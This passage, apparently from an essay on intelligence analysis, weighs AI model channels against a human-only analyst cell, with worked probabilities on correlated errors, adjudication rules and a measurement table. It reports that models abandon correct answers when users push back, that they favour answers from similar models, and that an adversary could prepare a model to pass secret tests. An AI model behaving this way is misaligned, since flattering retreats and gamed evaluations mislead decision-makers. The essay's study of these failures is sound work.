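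A split between channels justifies a meeting, while agreement is only modestly reassuring, as an example shows. Suppose the cabinet puts the chance of an attack at 30% before any channel reports, and each channel misses 10% of attacks and raises a false alarm over 10% of harmless build-ups. If the main model reports an exercise, the chance of an attack falls to 4.5%. If a second model agrees, an adjudicator who treats the two as independent would lower the estimate to 0.5%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.42, the correct figure is 2.4%, and with a correlation of 0.77 it is 3.7%.

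If the second channel reports an attack instead and the two channels are equally accurate, their reports cancel out and the chance of an attack returns to 30%, whatever the correlation between their errors. If the human-only cell errs twice as often as the model and that correlation is 0.3, a warning from the cell alone still raises the chance from 4.5% to about 12%.

Acting on every warning reduces missed attacks but increases needless call-ups of reserves. Of a hundred such build-ups, thirty end in an attack. A cabinet that follows the model alone misses three attacks and has seven needless call-ups. If it acts when either the model or an equally accurate cell gives a warning, it misses one attack and has eleven needless call-ups. If it waits for both, it misses five and has three needless call-ups. These figures again assume a correlation of 0.3 between the cell and the model. A meeting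 whenever the two disagree lets the cabinet seek more evidence before choosing between these rules, if the meeting can finish before the decision is due.

A model has no career to protect, so it could be useful for questioning one team's draft. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two members of the US Army's staff college, argues that leaders suppressed dissent before the Bay of Pigs and the Iraq war, and that an "incorruptible" AI sceptic could demand probabilities and make officials consider rival explanations. But a model from the main model's family would be a bad choice to chair the meeting and judge between channels, since models tend to favour answers from models like themselves.

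Models also sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. Nee and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer after a model had answered correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its answer 5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 19% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 48%. All three are older models, but a model choosing between a confident wrong draft and a hesitant right one faces similar pressure. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that Britain's National Health Service has evaluated Google's software as an arbiter when two human readers disagree about a mammogram. In screening, later diagnoses can show whether the arbiter chose well. A service has too few real attacks to check an arbiter this way, so it is better to give the model clerical work, such as listing which reports each channel cited, and leave the judgment to a person.

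Nee and colleagues recommend a workflow that "preserves independent proposals and then adjudicates disagreement". Each model first states its claim, confidence and assumptions without seeing the others' answers. It then faces challenges, and it may change its claim only if it names the new evidence that justifies the change. The adjudicator weighs the quality of the sources and the logic, and treats a majority as one consideration among several. The proposal rests on tests with multiple-choice questions, and nobody has yet tried the whole procedure on open-ended ones. Still, the first step takes little effort and is consistent with the other evidence, since people and models can discuss their answers later but can't recover an independent first view.

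### What the organisation would have to measure

None of these rules works without figures for the service's own people and models. Several checks in the table adapt Ghanem's proposals for software security.

| What the service needs to know | How it can find out | When to repeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel's accuracy and average lean, and the error correlation of every pair | Sealed probabilities from all channels on about three hundred factual questions | After any change of model, supplier, instructions or cell members |
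| How often all channels miss together | Disguised past deceptions, and invented cases with false reports planted in them | Every year, with new cases |
| Whether the cell can still work unaided | The share of deliberately planted errors that it catches in routine reports | Every few months |
| Whether the cell did work unaided | Access logs, and about fifty routine questions to see whether its correlation with the main model has risen | Every few months |
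| Whether each channel filed before seeing the others' views | Time stamps on the filings | Every crisis and exercise |
| Whether the adjudicator makes use of the cell | How often the final assessment moved towards the cell after a split, and which side proved right | Every year |

Ghanem wants organisations to measure again after every update. A service that keeps the cell's old sealed forecasts can do this without a new round of live forecasts each time. A new model can answer the same stored questions in an afternoon, using only the reports that existed when the cell answered them. The model must not be able to recall the outcomes. The service should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, because an adversary who learned them could prepare a model to pass.

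The planted errors also keep the analysts alert. Ghanem, citing research by Parasuraman and Manzey, notes that people gradually stop checking a reliable machine and become vigilant again when its reliability varies. An adjudicator who never overrules a model with a known error rate is probably not reviewing its work.

### Objections

If six people divide four hundred reports among themselves, they can file by hour twenty, in time for a cabinet that has thirty-six hours, and even a rough probability is enough to reveal a split. A cell takes good analysts away from other work, though one reserved for rare questions can spend most weeks on the routine forecasts that the measurements need. Those forecasts help keep unaided skills from fading, and AI may have a place in training. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who practised with the AI and then worked without it caught 74.7% of the positive cases,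 against 70.6% for those who had it only while working. The hardest objection is that leaders will ignore the slower channel, since a minister who has had a fluent AI summary since hour two may have decided by hour twenty. The service can hold back the models' assessment until the cell has filed, but it can't stop a minister from asking for it early.
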